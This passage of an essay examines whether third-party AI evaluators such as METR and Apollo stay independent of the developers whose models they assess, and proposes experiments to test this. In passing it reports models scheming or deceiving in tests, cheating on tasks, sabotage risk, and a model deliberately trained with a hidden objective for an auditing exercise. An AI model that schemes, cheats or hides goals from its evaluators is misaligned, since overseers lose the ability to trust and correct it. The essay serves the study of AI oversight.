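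In both reviews, METR criticised the reasoning or the wording but agreed that the risk was low. Apollo's advice went further, but it concerned a version that Anthropic never released. The companies may have been right about the risk, and no catastrophe has proved them wrong. Alternatively, evaluators may find it easier to criticise a developer's evidence than to tell it not to release a model. The published cases are consistent with either explanation.

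### Paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model

Apollo assessed Claude Opus 4 for a fee, and METR did so without payment. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible, and broadly agreed. Apollo's assessment sounds much harsher than METR's, although critics of fees would expect the paid evaluator to be more lenient.

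Their results can't be compared, however. Apollo tested an early version of the model, and METR's review covered the released one. Apollo also examined whether the model would scheme in test situations, while METR assessed whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that schemes often but badly could fail Apollo's test and still pose little risk of catastrophe. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also measured how long a software task Opus 4 could complete, but that measures ability and provides little evidence about honesty.

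GPT-5.6 Sol allows a slightly better comparison because METR and Apollo tested it at about the same time in 2026. METR's findings about cheating overlap with Apollo's tests for deception, but the two groups used different tasks and definitions of bad behaviour. If METR caught the model cheating in 20% of tasks and Apollo caught it deceiving in 5% of scenarios, the difference could come entirely from the tests.

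Duflo and colleagues cite a better comparison, a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. AI evaluators have no common scale like a credit rating, so even two reports on the same version of a model would be hard to compare in this way.

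### What the published record leaves out

Drug trials give some idea of how misleading published findings can be. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with all 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US regulator. Of the published trials, 94% appeared successful, but the regulator's analysis found that only 51% of the registered trials were. Most of the unsuccessful trials never appeared in a journal, and others appeared in a form that made them look successful. The researchers could discover this only because the regulator had a complete list of trials, and nobody has such a list for AI evaluations.

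METR has received access and tokens from xAI, but its list of model evaluation reports includes none on an xAI model. This is not evidence that anyone suppressed a report, because METR may have used the access for other research or published brief results elsewhere. But an outsider who saw only the list could not tell whether xAI had stopped a report. A published report can also be incomplete because of the evaluator's own choices, as when METR left some unflattering claims out of its pilot report.

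Tests that never took place are even harder to count. In the autumn of 2026, METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to test the company's unreleased models. That work may have filled the 11 weeks METR had. An evaluator may also avoid requests it expects the developer to refuse, and then it has no refusal to report.

Developers also decide which evaluators to invite. When Anthropic named its evaluators in October 2026, Apollo was not among them. Anthropic said it was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Apollo may have been one of those it left unnamed, or too busy with other work, and nothing public suggests that Apollo was left out because of its advice about Opus 4. But if a developer did drop an evaluator for being too strict, outsiders would probably see much the same thing.

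The published findings also come mostly from the companies that allow the most scrutiny. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than other developers, partly because Anthropic has shown it more. A developer that gives evaluators no access will have no unfavourable findings.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Copying the Gujarat experiment directly would take more assessments than the field produces. If evaluators wrongly cleared a model in 29% of ordinary assessments but only 6% of well-protected ones, as in Gujarat, researchers would need about 84 assessments, half of each kind, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If better protection reduced the error rate only to 19%, they would need about 570. In three and a half years, METR published 12 reports on models it had tested with developers.

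Pooled funding would be difficult to test for the same reason. Six companies signed the White House Accord, so a lottery could pick three of them to pay into a common pool a year before the others. Even if all three then received harsher reports than the rest, that result would have a one in 20 chance of occurring if pooling had no effect. Researchers could learn more by comparing how the same evaluator treated both groups, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms.

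Randomising smaller pieces of work would be more practical. A developer could give two groups of reviewers the same 300 records of its models' behaviour, without saying which model or company they came from. A lottery would decide whether each reviewer was paid by the developer, which might hire them again, or by a public body. If the reviewers paid by the developer consistently judged the records less severely, the terms of their work would be the likely reason. Reviewers might still recognise a model from its style, and a difference between the groups would not show which was right.

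Researchers could test whether weak safeguards change the findings by using models with known faults. Marks and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its inner workings or training data, did not. That exercise tested methods and access, but the same approach could test independence if researchers occasionally and secretly included such a model among the real ones that evaluators examine. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) with a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something at random to see whether the inspector reports it.

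An evaluator that missed the fault might be lenient or unskilled, so researchers would need to know what it had concluded in private. Evaluators could deposit a sealed draft with an outside body before showing anything to the developer. That body would later compare the draft with the published report, count the findings that had been softened or removed, and record the reasons. METR came close to this when it published both versions of its review of the February risk report. Sealed drafts would not reveal what an evaluator had decided not to investigate, but they would cost almost nothing and could start with the next assessment.

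A second team could also repeat some assessments using the same evidence, without seeing the first team's conclusions. This would show how much evaluators disagree for ordinary reasons, which researchers need to know before they attribute a difference to money or friendship. Two careful teams might well disagree about METR's study of Anthropic, since METR's own staff did.

All of these experiments need developers to cooperate, and those with the least to hide would probably volunteer first. In Gujarat, the regulator wrote to the factories to tell them which rules now applied. Unless a government does the same for AI developers, the results may understate the pressure evaluators face at companies that refuse to take part.
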